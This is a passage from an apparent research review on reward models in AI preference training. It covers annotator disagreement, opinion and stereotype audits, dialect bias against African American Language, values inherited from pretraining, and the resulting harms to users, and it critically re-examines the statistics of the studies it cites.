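| Taste, mainly in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Two different ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |
| Refusal on safety grounds | 16% | 0% |
| Complying or refusing | 5% | 4% |
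| Refusal because the model says it can't do the task | 4% | 4% |
| Errors in an answer | 14% | 24% |

Most of the disagreement in these datasets is therefore about style. Someone who likes short answers and keeps getting long ones also has a minority preference that the scores leave out, but this matters less than having a chatbot that always puts career before family. Disputes over values may be rare in these datasets because, as explained in the second section, casual requests seldom raise them.

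Zhang and colleagues take the table as evidence that most disagreement comes from individual taste rather than mistakes, but the labels alone can't establish that. Two answers to the same prompt nearly always differ in length, so a reader looking for a reason for the disagreement will often settle on length, even if the dissenting annotator misclicked. A stronger test would be to mix in undisputed pairs, hide the votes, and check whether the supposed causes appear more often in the disputed pairs.

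### Testing the noise explanation

The share of contested pairs doesn't settle the question either, because a fairly low error rate could produce it. A pair is contested if just one of MultiPref's four annotators dissents. If all four wanted the same answer and each independently made a mistake 12% of the time, they would disagree on 1 − 0.88⁴ − 0.12⁴, or about 40% of pairs, ignoring ties and the strength of preferences. Zhang and colleagues found 39%.

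With more annotators, this explanation becomes testable. If 25 people all wanted the same answer and made mistakes 12% of the time, about three would dissent on a typical pair, and ten or more would dissent on fewer than one pair in 2,000. In Jiang and colleagues' data, the splits vary widely from pair to pair and many are close to even, a pattern that carelessness at a constant rate can't produce.

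Indifference, however, can produce a nearly even split. If two answers are about equally good, 25 people might each choose almost at random, without any lasting preference. The strength of people's preferences is some evidence that indifference isn't the full explanation. Annotators significantly preferred opposite answers in 11% of all MultiPref pairs and 15% of all HelpSteer2 pairs, whereas indifferent people should mostly report ties or slight preferences. Careless annotators can also exaggerate, so these figures are only a rough guide to how much strong disagreement there is.

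The most direct test is to ask the same people again. Let q be the chance that a given person chooses answer A, which may differ from person to person. If each choice is a fresh draw, then

$$P(\text{one person repeats a choice}) - P(\text{two people match}) = 2\,\mathrm{Var}(q)$$

Suppose 73% of choices favour A over B. Two people picked at random then agree 61% of the time, whatever the reason for the split. If everyone has a 73% chance of choosing A, a person asked twice also gives the same answer 61% of the time. If 73 people in 100 always choose A and the other 27 always choose B, a person asked twice always gives the same answer. The difference between how often people repeat their own answer and how often two people agree therefore measures how much of the split comes from lasting differences between people.

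The studies described so far collected one judgement per person on each item. With more annotators, researchers could measure the splits more precisely, but they still couldn't separate taste from indifference. Asking each person again could help, because people who are indifferent are more likely to change their answer. Researchers should wait before asking again, since people may remember their first choice. They should also swap the order of the answers, because an annotator who always clicks the first one would otherwise seem to have a stable preference.

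Datasets that link choices to individuals, such as PRISM and Community Alignment, allow another test without asking anyone twice. If a person's choices on some prompts predict their choices on others, for example because they nearly always prefer the shorter answer, random slips can't explain the pattern. Weaker evidence comes from reward models that predict a spread of scores. Zhang and colleagues trained one that identified contested pairs in HelpSteer2 from the text alone with a score of 0.65, where guessing gets 0.5. Disagreement is therefore partly predictable, which rules out purely random clicking, but it would also be predictable if some pairs left people indifferent.

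### Several acceptable answers in Malaysia

A forced choice between two answers produces a winner even when a person finds both acceptable. Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Consensus*, avoided this by asking Malaysian participants whether each answer was acceptable. They built prompts from topics in local online discussions, such as the use of Malay in private companies. Three language models answered each prompt, and three participants judged all three answers and gave reasons. The final data cover 20 participants and 107 prompts.

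On 85 of the prompts (79%), two or more answers each won approval from at least two of the three participants. Keeping only the most accepted answer would discard the others. One of the team's examples is the date of Malaysia's independence, which could be 1957, when the Federation of Malaya became independent, or 1963, when Malaya joined with Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore to form Malaysia.

The 79% figure is almost exactly what random ratings would give. Participants marked 625 of 963 answers acceptable, or 65%. If each rating were an independent draw with that chance, an answer would win at least two of three approvals 72% of the time:

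$$3(0.65)^2(0.35) + (0.65)^3 \approx 0.72$$

By the same formula, about 80% of prompts with three answers would have two or more with majority support. A stricter count gives a similar result. All three participants approved of the same two or more answers on 21% of prompts, compared with the 18% expected by chance.

Chua and colleagues deny that participants who accepted many answers did so indiscriminately, because most of the answers they accepted had majority support. But random ratings would also produce this pattern, since an answer needs only two approvals and the participant's own is one of them. The written reasons are better evidence of real judgement, at least in the examples the team chose to publish. In one case, a discarded answer was approved because it explained the tension between national language identity and the way private companies communicate.

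Even if every rating was careful, the study does not measure disagreement. When all three participants accept two answers, a chatbot that gives only one still satisfies all three. The loss of variety may matter to society, but no participant's preference has been overridden. A reward model fitted to these ratings would also score two equally accepted answers about the same, and 44 of the 107 prompts had no single most accepted answer. Training could still amplify a small difference between their scores, as the third section explained.

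Chua and colleagues don't present their results as a national estimate. They selected 44 people but had usable records for only 20. They also assigned prompts at random, so people from outside Sabah or Sarawak may have judged questions about those states.

### Predicting what one person wants

Some evidence comes from people's written accounts of what they want from an answer rather than from quick clicks. *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) used 2,830 questions from different users, each with a list of points the user wanted the answer to address. Gemini 3 Flash wrote one answer that followed the list and one that deliberately avoided it. The reward models then had to score the first answer higher without seeing the list or any other information about the user, a task where guessing would be right half the time.

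| Scorer | Arts and entertainment | Lifestyle and personal development | Society and culture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 72% | 76% | 76% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 67% | 71% | 74% |
| GPT-5.1 | 65% | 71% | 67% |
| InternLM2-7B reward model | 66% | 72% | 75% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, 8B version | 67% | 67% | 72% |

The first three are general language models asked to pick the better answer, and the other two are ordinary reward models that give each answer a score. Developers have since released newer versions of the general models. Gemini 3 Flash also wrote the answers, so it may have had an advantage.

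Since the models knew nothing about the user, these figures measure how often a general standard of quality agrees with what a particular person asked for, not how well the models adapt to that person. The better-performing models picked the answer that ignored the user's wishes for between a quarter and a third of users. The benchmark probably makes the task easier, because the answers that followed the list were also somewhat better overall. On society and culture, human raters gave those answers 4.97 out of 5 for helpfulness, compared with 4.30 for the others. The benchmark is also artificial, since few real answers are written to avoid everything a user cares about.

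Giving reward models the user's past questions made them less accurate. Ma and colleagues trained a separate model to turn those questions into a list of what the user probably wanted, and this often made the reward models more accurate than they were with no history. When given a list of what the user actually wanted, they were nearly perfect. Reward models seem to struggle mostly with working out what the user wants, and less with recognising an answer that provides it.

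Ma and colleagues also tested whether a reward model's accuracy on their benchmark predicts the quality of a chatbot built with it. They used six reward models in two ways: to choose the best of 16 answers from a very small language model, and to train that language model by reinforcement learning. Another language model then graded the answers against each user's list. The rank correlation between benchmark accuracy and final quality was 0.26 for choosing answers and 0.37 for training. Ma and colleagues call this a strong link, and it was stronger than for two earlier benchmarks. Some of their other measures, which give more weight to the top of the ranking, were higher. But with only six reward models, a rank correlation must be about 0.89 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. A developer who chose a reward model by its score on this benchmark would still have little assurance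 that the resulting chatbot would serve individual users better.

### Whether different chatbots give the same answers

A person who dislikes one chatbot's answers can try another, but this helps only if the other one answers differently. Jiang and colleagues tested whether different models give different answers by collecting 50 answers from each of 25 models to each of 100 open-ended prompts. They measured similarity, with a maximum of 1, using an embedding model, which turns texts into lists of numbers so that texts with related meanings get similar lists. Answers from the same model had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Between different models, the average ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o sometimes used the same phrases to advertise a phone case.

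Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) argue in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that these numbers are hard to interpret without a suitable comparison. Jiang and colleagues compared them with the similarity between answers to unrelated prompts, which is only about 0.1. Schaeffer and colleagues instead used answers to the same prompt that express different ideas, such as "time is a river" and "time is a thief". These pairs had a typical similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and 20–32% of them exceeded 0.8. In the original data, 61% of same-prompt pairs exceeded 0.8, even with a sampling method meant to increase variety. Much of the similarity therefore comes from answering the same question, but pairs in the original data still exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often as pairs expressing different ideas.

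When asked for a metaphor about time, 15 newer models compared it to a river in 80.5% of 750 answers. The share was 90.2% in 2,150 answers from Jiang and colleagues' models. Less common ideas also appeared. Across 12 topics, asking for something original reduced the most common idea's average share from 48% to about 35%, but it didn't significantly increase the number of distinct ideas.

Neither team tested whether reward models cause this concentration. Jiang and colleagues mention shared training data, training on other models' output and the alignment process as possible causes. Slocum and colleagues' experiments showed that preference training can reduce variety, but models trained on the same text might favour the river metaphor even without it.

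People may also favour the river as a metaphor for time, since it is one of the oldest. Researchers need human answers to the same prompts to tell whether chatbots' answers are less varied than those of the people who use them. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers for three prompts, but did not use the submissions because they suspected that language models had written most of them.

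## Evidence on social groups, opinions and dialects

Social groups are easier to study than scattered individuals who share a minority preference, because survey researchers and linguists have already recorded how groups differ. Most audits of reward models therefore compare groups. They regularly find that reward models treat groups differently, but their results are much less consistent about which groups do worst.

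### Whose survey answers reward models match

Between March and November 2024, Yang ran seven open reward models, all now old, on 493 OpinionQA questions and on the PRISM data. The models best matched the views of Southerners with less formal education. Overall alignment varied widely between models. On PRISM, it was lowest for Beaver and highest for the larger of two Pythia models.

The models' rankings of the groups were more stable. On OpinionQA, the rank correlation between two models averaged 0.67, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. It was 0.91 for income groups and 0.83 for political parties, but only 0.30 for ethnic groups and 0.05 for citizens and non-citizens. With only two groups, the correlation between any two models is either 1 or -1, so an average of 0.05 means that five of the seven models matched one group better and two matched the other. On PRISM, the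 correlations were lower, between 0.08 and 0.66 depending on the attribute. The claim that reward models rank groups similarly therefore holds best for income, party and age in American surveys.

Even there, the models need not share any opinions. As explained in the fourth section, a model that scores every option nearly equally seems to fit the groups whose answers are most evenly spread. Seven such models would rank the groups in much the same order, even if none had learned anything about the questions.

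Santurkar and colleagues reported a very different pattern for language models in 2023. Models without preference training most closely matched people on lower incomes, but OpenAI's models trained with human feedback leaned towards liberal, richer and more educated respondents. Yang used the same surveys and extended the same metric, so it is odd that reward models, which are supposed to drive that training, lean the other way.

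The two results can both be right. Suppose that graduates split 60/30/10 over three ordered options and people without a degree split 40/35/25. A reward model's scores imply shares of 37/33/30, and a developer trains a chatbot against it with β at 0.1, from a starting model that gives each option equally often:

| | Shares of the three options | Alignment with graduates | Alignment with people without a degree |
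|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 37/33/30 | 0.79 | 0.96 |
| Trained chatbot | 69/22/9 | 0.95 | 0.77 |

The reward model seems to represent people without a degree, and the chatbot trained on its scores seems to represent graduates. The only change between the two rows is that training amplified small differences in score. This would not explain a liberal lean if liberals disagree among themselves about as much as conservatives do.

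Differences in preference data are another possible explanation. OpenAI trained its models on the choices of its own contractors, while the developers of Yang's seven models used other data. Nobody has yet separated these explanations, but a researcher could do so by testing a reward model and the chatbot trained against it on the same questions.

These surveys cover only American opinion. On GlobalOpinionQA, Durmus and colleagues found that an Anthropic language model's answers were by default closest to those of people in the United States and some European and South American countries. Translating the questions into another language did not necessarily make the answers closest to those of that language's speakers. This test, too, measured a finished language model and not the reward model used to train it.

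### Agreement with people's choices between answers

Li, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Not All Voices Are Rewarded Equally*, avoided survey questions and used the ratings that PRISM's participants gave to chatbot answers. They turned each person's ratings into pairs and checked how often a reward model preferred the same answer as the person. For nine reward models and nine attributes, they then reported the gap between the group with the highest agreement and the group with the lowest:

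| Attribute | Smallest gap among the nine models | Largest gap |
|---|---|---|
| Gender | 0.8 points | 5.6 points |
| Age | 1.0 | 5.4 |
| Location | 2.7 | 8.1 |
| Ethnicity | 3.5 | 8.4 |
| English proficiency | 4.2 | 11.1 |
| Religion | 7.8 | 16.1 |

Li and colleagues name location, ethnicity and religion as the most critical attributes. But the gap between the best and worst group also tends to be larger when there are more groups or the groups are smaller. If a reward model agreed with everyone 65% of the time and each group supplied 200 comparisons, chance alone would produce an average gap of about 6 points with three groups and about 10 points with ten. The study's breakdown of viewpoints covers three genders and ten religions. One of the nine models, RISE-Judge, had a religion gap of 10.1 points that was not statistically significant (p = 0.22).

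The evidence is firmer for ethnicity, where the differences were significant for all nine models, and for location, where they were significant for eight. Even these p-values are probably too small, because a chi-squared test treats comparisons as independent, but a participant who rates four answers produces six comparisons, and most participants rated several sets. Resampling whole participants would give a more accurate margin of error.

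A reward model may have a low agreement rate with a group because it gives higher scores to answers the group dislikes, because the group's members disagree with one another more, or because they choose less consistently. In the last two cases, a reward model trained only on that group would also agree with its members less often.

In a second experiment, Li and colleagues had language models such as GPT-4o answer controversial questions as a member of each group would, and then scored the answers. Non-religious viewpoints averaged −6.33 and Buddhist ones −7.23. If the scores follow the Bradley–Terry scale, this gap implies a 71% chance that the non-religious answer would be preferred. However, Occhipinti and colleagues found that instruction-tuned models given a demographic profile tend to exaggerate how the group differs, so the low Buddhist score may reflect exaggerated answers rather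 than what Buddhists would actually say.

### Stereotypes

Stereotype tests are easier to interpret than opinion surveys in one respect, because their designers have marked which answer is the stereotype. Yang used two such tests, BBQ and StereoSet. In BBQ, a short story about two people is followed by a question, such as which of them committed a crime. The reward model scores a stereotyped answer, the opposite answer and "unknown". In StereoSet, it scores possible continuations of a sentence about a member of a group.

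The seven models' results had little in common here. Beaver never gave "unknown" the top score, while the smaller Pythia model favoured it. Once Yang removed that option, Beaver chose the stereotyped answer 55% of the time on questions where that answer was correct half the time. But Beaver also got 55% of the questions wrong, which is worse than chance, so its stereotyped answers may simply reflect poor comprehension of the stories. All the models did worse on questions about disabled people than on questions about groups such as women or Hispanic people.

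Ghazaryan and Dönmez (2026), in *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased*, first released as *Misaligned by Reward*, tested stronger models and found a clearer pattern. They ran 27 reward models and preference-trained language models, and analysed five that score highly on RewardBench, a standard benchmark for reward models. One StereoSet test has 2,123 pairs, each with a stereotypical continuation and one that contradicts the stereotype. Converted from log-odds into percentages, the results for an 8-billion-parameter Skywork model were:

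| Type of stereotype | Pairs | Share in which the model preferred the stereotype |
|---|---|---|
| Gender | 242 | 64% |
| Occupation | 827 | 58% |
| Race | 976 | 43% |
| Religion | 78 | 40% |
| All | 2,123 | 51% |

The total looks neutral only because opposite tendencies cancel out. Of the 16 dedicated reward models in the wider set, 12 significantly preferred gender stereotypes and 12 preferred occupational ones, and none significantly preferred the reverse. On race, they split evenly, with seven each way. The religion figures are based on few pairs, and for Skywork the difference from 50% could be due to chance.

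A model can also avoid stereotypes by ignoring the context. Given a stereotypical continuation and an unrelated sentence, InternLM2-7B preferred the unrelated sentence in 56% of pairs. But when the prompt explicitly asked for a continuation, that share fell to about 13%, and the model went from mildly avoiding stereotypes to mildly preferring them.

Two tests of the same bias can also give different results. Another model, ArmoRM, had the strongest preference for gender stereotypes of the five on StereoSet. On WinoGender, which changes only the pronoun in a sentence about someone's job, it preferred "he" and "she" almost equally often. Both results can hold because a model can score the pronouns equally and still favour text in which women behave in stereotyped ways. A developer who ran only WinoGender would have concluded that the model was fair.

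Across 24 reward models, those with higher RewardBench scores avoided racial and religious stereotypes more often, with rank correlations of 0.56 and 0.52. The correlations disappeared when Ghazaryan and Dönmez compared only reward models built on the same family of pretrained models. The family predicted how often a reward model avoided these stereotypes better than its RewardBench score did, which suggests that some of what looks like learned preference was already in the pretrained models.

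Reward models for image generators can have similar problems. Developers use these models to filter images and fine-tune generators. Bias in the prompts, images or human rankings can carry over into the models' scores.

### African American Language

A reward model can also treat speakers of different dialects unequally, even when the content of what they say is the same. Many Black people in the US and Canada speak African American Language (AAL), also called African American English, a variety of English with its own grammar and pronunciation.

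Mire and colleagues tested 17 reward models on 1,843 RewardBench items, each with a prompt, a better answer and a worse one. They rewrote all three texts in African American Language (AAL) with programs that apply ten rules of grammar and ten of pronunciation. Average accuracy fell from about 78% to about 74%. Every model did worse, by 1 to 7 percentage points, and the drop was statistically significant for 12 of them.

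In one item, a user asks for a partner's iPhone PIN. A reward model correctly gave the higher score to a refusal for the mainstream version of the prompt, but when the prompt read "What my partner iPhone PIN?" it gave the higher score to an answer that supplied a number. Mire and colleagues picked such cases as illustrations, so the cases don't show how often a change of dialect affects safety.

All 17 reward models also scored answers in mainstream English above the African American Language (AAL) versions of the same answers, even when the prompt was in AAL. The average difference was between 0.34 and 0.85 standard deviations, which is moderate to large.

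But the rewritten text may partly explain this result. AAL-speaking linguistics students rated the pronunciation program's output 4.69 out of 5 for keeping the meaning but only 3.01 for naturalness. A reward model that penalizes awkward writing would give such text lower scores in any dialect. Mire and colleagues also assumed that the better answer stays better after rewriting.

Their test on human-written text gave a much weaker result. It used 2,365 pairs, mostly AAL tweets and mainstream versions written by a person. Six of the 17 models scored the mainstream versions higher, nine scored the AAL originals higher, and two showed no significant preference. This test has its own problems, because the texts had no prompt, tweets look little like chatbot answers, and a spontaneous tweet may read better than someone's paraphrase of it.

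Reward models are less accurate on machine-rewritten African American Language (AAL), but the evidence that they penalize AAL in general is weak. A better test would have AAL speakers write the prompts and choose between the answers. It would also include a control, such as mainstream English with an equal number of unfamiliar spellings, to distinguish a penalty on the dialect from a penalty on any unusual text.

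The pull towards mainstream replies doesn't necessarily go against speakers' wishes. Mire and colleagues cite research in which AAL speakers found a chatbot that used AAL less trustworthy, and less suited to its role, than one that used standard English. A drop in accuracy is harder to defend, because a speaker who would rather read mainstream English still wants the better answer.

### Where in training a dialect penalty arises

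Research from 2026 suggests that dialect matters at every stage, so fixing the reward model alone may not be enough. *The Dialect Tax* (Elle, 2026), by the same Oxford researcher as *Reward Model Perspectives*, began with the tokenizer, which cuts text into pieces before a language model reads it. AAL texts needed on average 0.07 more pieces per word than their standard equivalents. Forcing nine models to read letter by letter removed that disadvantage, but the gap in accuracy on reasoning questions widened in five models and narrowed in four. At least part of the problem must therefore lie in the models' parameters.

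Elle also measured how each text would change a model's parameters during pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. Two versions of the same problem, one in AAL and one in standard English, changed the parameters in less similar directions than two unrelated texts in standard English did. Reward models scored isolated words found only in AAL above words found only in standard English, but they penalised AAL in full reasoning texts, by amounts that varied with the task and the model. This inconsistency fits Mire and colleagues' conflicting results.

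*LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) tested six language models. Even after a passage in African American Language (AAL), all six assigned a higher probability to a continuation in standard English than to one in AAL. The models differed more when they had to choose between the two. Phi-4 chose the standard version 60% of the time, DeepSeek-R1 chose each about half the time, and Gemma-3 chose the AAL version 63% of the time.

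Kou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Answering in the User's Variety*, followed ten open models for which the developers had released a copy after every stage. They wrote 287 requests in standard American English and in six other varieties, among them British English, AAL and Singlish, which people speak in Singapore. They then measured how far each copy's replies moved towards the user's variety, on a scale where 1 means that the replies differ as much as the requests do. OLMo-2-7B scored:

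| Stage of training | British spelling | AAL |
|---|---|---|
| After pretraining | 0.171 | 0.022 |
| After fine-tuning on example answers | 0.120 | near 0 |
| After preference training | 0.058 | near 0 |

The model hardly matched AAL to begin with, and preference training had almost nothing left to remove. The replies alone would suggest that preference training mostly affected British users. But these models learned through DPO, where the change in a reply's probability acts as its reward, so Kou and colleagues could also measure what the training favoured. For each reply y to a prompt x, they took the average change per token:

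$$\hat r(x,y) = \frac{1}{|y|}\big[\log \pi_{\text{after}}(y\mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{before}}(y\mid x)\big]$$

They then compared a reply in the user's variety, y_v, with a standard reply of the same content, y_std, for a user who writes in the variety (x_v) and for one who writes standard English (x_std):

$$\text{matching bonus} = \big[\hat r(x_v,y_v)-\hat r(x_v,y_{\text{std}})\big] - \big[\hat r(x_{\text{std}},y_v)-\hat r(x_{\text{std}},y_{\text{std}})\big]$$

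Subtracting the second bracket removes any general preference for or against the variety. The result measures how much more the training favours a matching reply when the user writes in that variety.

In OLMo-2-7B, the bonus was −0.018 for AAL and +0.002 for British spelling. After adjusting for reply length and how likely the replies were beforehand, Kou and colleagues found that preference training favoured matching British and Australian spelling over matching AAL and Singlish in all ten models. The average difference was 0.020 per token, which compounds to a factor of about seven in relative probability over a 100-token reply.

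Kou and colleagues added this comparison after registering their plans. Their registered analysis pointed the same way in nine of the ten models but was statistically clear in only two, and without the adjustment the result reversed in one large model. They also predicted that the gap in replies between prestigious and stigmatised varieties would grow during preference training, but it did not. After pretraining, the models already matched the more prestigious varieties more than the stigmatised ones.

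Prestige alone doesn't explain matching in deployed products either. Across five chatbots, matching was at most 0.009 for AAL and 0.089 to 0.207 for British spelling, but 0.116 to 0.502 for Nigerian Pidgin, which, like AAL, is stigmatised.

### Values that reward models inherit from pretraining

Developers usually build a reward model by taking a language model pretrained on large amounts of text and training it further to predict preferences. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) looked for associations that remain from pretraining. They had reward models score every word or word fragment in their vocabularies as an answer to the question of what, in one word, is the greatest thing ever. A reward model built on Google's Gemma gave its top scores to versions of "Love", while one built on Meta's Llama scored "Freedom" higher,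 although the same developer had trained both on the same preference data.

In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) tested this more widely with ten reward models and 54 versions of the question. They used lists of words that psychologists associate with personal achievement, such as "success", or with relationships, such as "friends". Llama-based models ranked the achievement words higher than Gemma-based models did, and the relationship words lower. The same difference appeared in the word probabilities of the Llama and Gemma models themselves, before any preference training.

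They then trained their own reward models from a small Llama and a small Gemma, using identical data and settings. On about 77,000 comparisons, the gap between the two narrowed early but stopped closing about a third of the way through training. With a second, larger dataset, the gap shrank substantially only after roughly 100,000 comparisons or more. A reward model built on Qwen, from the Chinese company Alibaba, still differed from both after 100,000 comparisons. Two models that other researchers had trained on more than 630,000 comparisons also remained far apart, though their training method deliberately preserved some of the original model's abilities and may have preserved its values too.

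A likely reason is that preference data only constrain the scores of answers similar to those annotators compared. For other answers, the reward model extrapolates from what it learned in pretraining. If so, more comparisons about recipes and computer code would do little to correct a slant in how the model scores answers about family duty.

The difference between achievement and relationships resembles the difference between answers A and B in the example of the woman with the ageing mother. A developer who chose Llama over Gemma might have unintentionally favoured the answer about the woman's career. However, Christian and colleagues tested only very short answers, and their experiments don't show which reward model is closer to what people want.

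The pretrained model can also influence the chatbot twice, once through the reward model and once as the starting point of training. Suppose the starting model gives A twice as often as B, and the reward model has inherited a 0.1-point lead for A. With β at 0.1, the trained chatbot gives A about 5.4 times as often as B (2 × e^(0.1/0.1)), even though no annotator expressed that preference.

Better preference data can still help, but a model may need a lot of it. Kou and colleagues found signs of dialect in only 0.81% of the prompts in the data used to train OLMo-2-7B. They retrained a smaller model in the same family with extra pairs that favoured replies in AAL or Singlish. Adding 20,000 pairs, which made up 14% of the data, made no detectable difference to dialect features that the pairs hadn't covered. Adding 60,000, which made up 33%, led the model to match users' dialect more in all four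 runs, but it also began to use dialect with people who had written in standard English.

Developers can check whether their preference data are strong enough to override pretraining by repeating Christian and colleagues' experiment. This involves training two reward models on the same data, starting from different pretrained models. If the two still rank answers A and B differently, the ranking depends on the choice of pretrained model rather than on the annotators' choices.

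## What harm follows for people and for public opinion

No study so far seems to follow a skewed reward score all the way to a harmed person. The case for harm instead joins four claims, and the evidence for each comes from different experiments:

1. A skewed score changes what the chatbot writes.
2. The chatbot's text reaches users, who mostly accept it.
3. Some people then get worse service or unfair treatment, or change their opinions.
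4. Across many users, these effects change culture and public opinion.

Experiments support the claims about what the chatbot writes and people's acceptance of it fairly well. Plenty of evidence also points to harm to individuals, but most of it comes from finished language models, whose behaviour depends on much more than a reward model. Claims about effects on whole societies are mostly inferred from short experiments.

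### From the score to the user's text

Slocum and colleagues' experiments, described in the third section, showed that preference training changes a model's output. In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) studied how a reward model affects the people who use that output. They asked British adults to write paragraphs about political proposals. A 2025 Claude, DeepSeek or ChatGPT model then wrote a version from the writer's opinion rating, bullet points or full paragraph, and the writer could edit the result. Readers unaware of the AI rated both versions. In the main study, with 1,501 writers and 10,017 readers, the AI versions made writers seem about 4.5 points more extreme on a 100-point scale.

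In a follow-up with 769 new writers, the researchers trained two reward models on the readers' ratings, one to predict the stance readers would see in an AI paragraph and the other to predict the stance they would see in the writer's own paragraph. The AI then produced several candidates, and the system kept the one whose predicted stance was closest to that of the writer's paragraph. This cut the distortion from 7.4 points to 3.4, whereas instructing the AI to preserve the writer's stance made no significant difference. The choice of reward model can therefore change how strangers see the person using the tool. However, the researchers used the reward models only to choose among finished paragraphs, not to train the AI.

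Writers edited the AI paragraphs only 23% of the time, mostly lightly, and preferred them to their own 63% of the time. Yet most writers said they didn't want AI to make them seem more extreme, and warning them that it might do so didn't reliably change how often they edited or preferred the AI paragraphs. Correcting the distortion lowered the preference for AI text from 58.9% to 48.8%, probably because the corrected paragraphs also seemed less clear and confident. Training an ordinary reward model on these writers' choices would probably make it favour the distortion that most of them said they didn't want.

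### Worse service for some users

Quality-of-service harm occurs when a system works worse for some people than for others. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier experiment in which Fleisig and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 informal prompts that native speakers had written in ten English dialects. The models understood some dialects poorly and gave worse responses. Mire and colleagues found that reward models are less accurate on African American Language (AAL). This could contribute to the worse responses, but so could a lack of dialect text in pretraining.

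Culture can matter even when everyone writes standard English. In *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (2024), 60 lifelong residents of India and 58 of the US wrote about a favourite food, a celebrity and a festival, and wrote a leave request to their boss. GPT-4o offered suggestions to a random group in each country as they typed. The most common suggestions included pizza and sushi for the food and Christmas for the festival.

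The suggestions saved Indian writers 35% of their time and American writers 30%, a difference that could be due to chance. The study still argues that Indians got less out of each suggestion, because they accepted more of them (25%, compared with 19%) and modified at least one in 63.5% of tasks, compared with 59.4% for Americans.

The evidence that Indian writers received a worse service is weaker than the study suggests. The researchers tested the 4-point gap in modifications by drawing 100 resamples from the same data and treating them as independent observations, which can make almost any gap look significant. The spread of those resamples implies a margin of error of about 12 points. Their measure of benefit also divides writing speed by the number of accepted suggestions, so it tends to fall for writers who accept more. The experiment does show that the suggestions fitted Indian writers'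 lives less well, but not that the tool did less to speed up their writing.

Harm is harder to study when people with minority preferences don't belong to a group defined by something like country or dialect. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale found that some people want an AI to behave like a human and others object to it. A chatbot that behaves like a human with everyone serves the objectors less well, but an audit by country or dialect might miss this. The size of this harm is unknown. Someone who dislikes a chatbot's tone may lose very little, but someone who asks about her duty to her mother and keeps getting career advice may stop asking.

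### Demeaning or missing portrayals

Representational harm occurs when a system portrays a group in a demeaning or stereotyped way, or leaves it out. In the experiment with Indian and American writers, unaided essays about Diwali often described its religious meaning and forms of worship. One essay written with AI gave the festival's lights and sweets as the writer's reasons for loving it. The researchers chose such examples by reading the essays, so the examples show what can get lost but not how often this happens.

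AI can also remove signs of who is writing. In Röttger and colleagues' main study, AI assistance multiplied the odds that readers took the writer for a native English speaker by 4.1 and the odds that they inferred a higher income by 4.4. *Can We Still Trace L1 Signals?* (2026) found that rewriting research abstracts with a language model weakened the traces of the author's native language. The paper treats this result as an upper limit on the current effect, because few researchers have AI rewrite a whole abstract.

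Losing these traces may help the writer. A migrant applying for a job might be glad that nobody can guess her first language. But if most migrants write with AI, readers will see fewer texts that sound like migrants' own writing, and migrants who write without AI will stand out more. Röttger and colleagues also had 802 readers divide real money between themselves and the author of a paragraph, who could return some of it. Readers entrusted 1.56p more, out of 20p, to authors whose paragraphs were AI-assisted, which puts people who write without AI at a disadvantage.

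Stereotyped portrayals can influence the people who read them. In the third experiment of *Stereotypical bias amplification and reversal in an experimental model of human interaction*, about 190 participants chose traits for male and female characters, first alone and then with short character descriptions from GPT-3.5. Stereotyped descriptions made people's choices more stereotyped, and descriptions that challenged the stereotype reversed this tendency. Because the researchers controlled which descriptions people saw, the experiment doesn't measure how biased chatbots usually are.

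### Dialect prejudice in decisions about people

Language models also affect people who may never have used a chatbot, for example when an employer uses a model to screen job applications. In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) adapted a method from sociolinguistics in which listeners hear the same content in two dialects and judge the speakers. They gave language models texts in African American Language and in standard American English, such as "I be so happy" and "I am so happy", and asked about the writer without mentioning race.

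Hofmann and colleagues found that, across 12 language models, the adjectives most strongly associated with speakers of African American Language (AAL) were more negative than any recorded human stereotypes of African Americans, including those from the 1930s. The models matched AAL speakers with less prestigious jobs. In hypothetical murder cases, they chose the death penalty significantly more often when the defendant's statement was in AAL. Hofmann and colleagues also tested Appalachian English and deliberately garbled text, and concluded that a general bias against dialects or errors couldn't explain the results.

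When Hofmann and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 directly about African Americans, the models gave only positive stereotypes, although their hidden associations with African American Language (AAL) were all negative. The researchers conclude that training on human feedback hides the prejudice without removing it. A plausible reason is that annotators can penalise an insult they see, but comparing two ordinary chat answers rarely reveals what a model assumes about people who write in a dialect. However, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 differ from the older models in much more than human feedback, so comparing them with those models doesn't isolate the effect of the feedback.

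Kondapally and colleagues tested newer models, including DeepSeek-V3 and a small version of Llama 3.1, on 2,019 pairs of tweets with the same meaning, one in African American Language (AAL) and one in standard English. The models rated each tweet from 1 to 5 on 12 traits, such as intelligence and rudeness. They rated the AAL tweets worse, and the gap grew when they rated both versions side by side. It grew further when the prompt named the dialect, whereas the models in the earlier study had sounded more favourable when race was explicit. Some other versions of Llama did not consistently show the side-by-side effect.

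Kondapally and colleagues point out that recruiters who use AI to rank candidates also have it compare texts side by side. An audit in which the model rates each candidate separately could therefore underestimate the prejudice. The researchers tried to reduce the prejudice by training a model to give both versions of a tweet the same ratings. The training narrowed the gap for several traits when the model rated tweets one at a time, but helped less consistently when it compared them.

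The problem also extends beyond English. *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects* (2025) found that nearly all the models it tested associated dialect speakers with negative traits, though they often rated these speakers as friendlier. When models from the same family differed significantly in the decision task, the larger one was more biased against dialect text in all 22 comparisons. This may be because larger models are better at recognising a dialect and the stereotypes that go with it.

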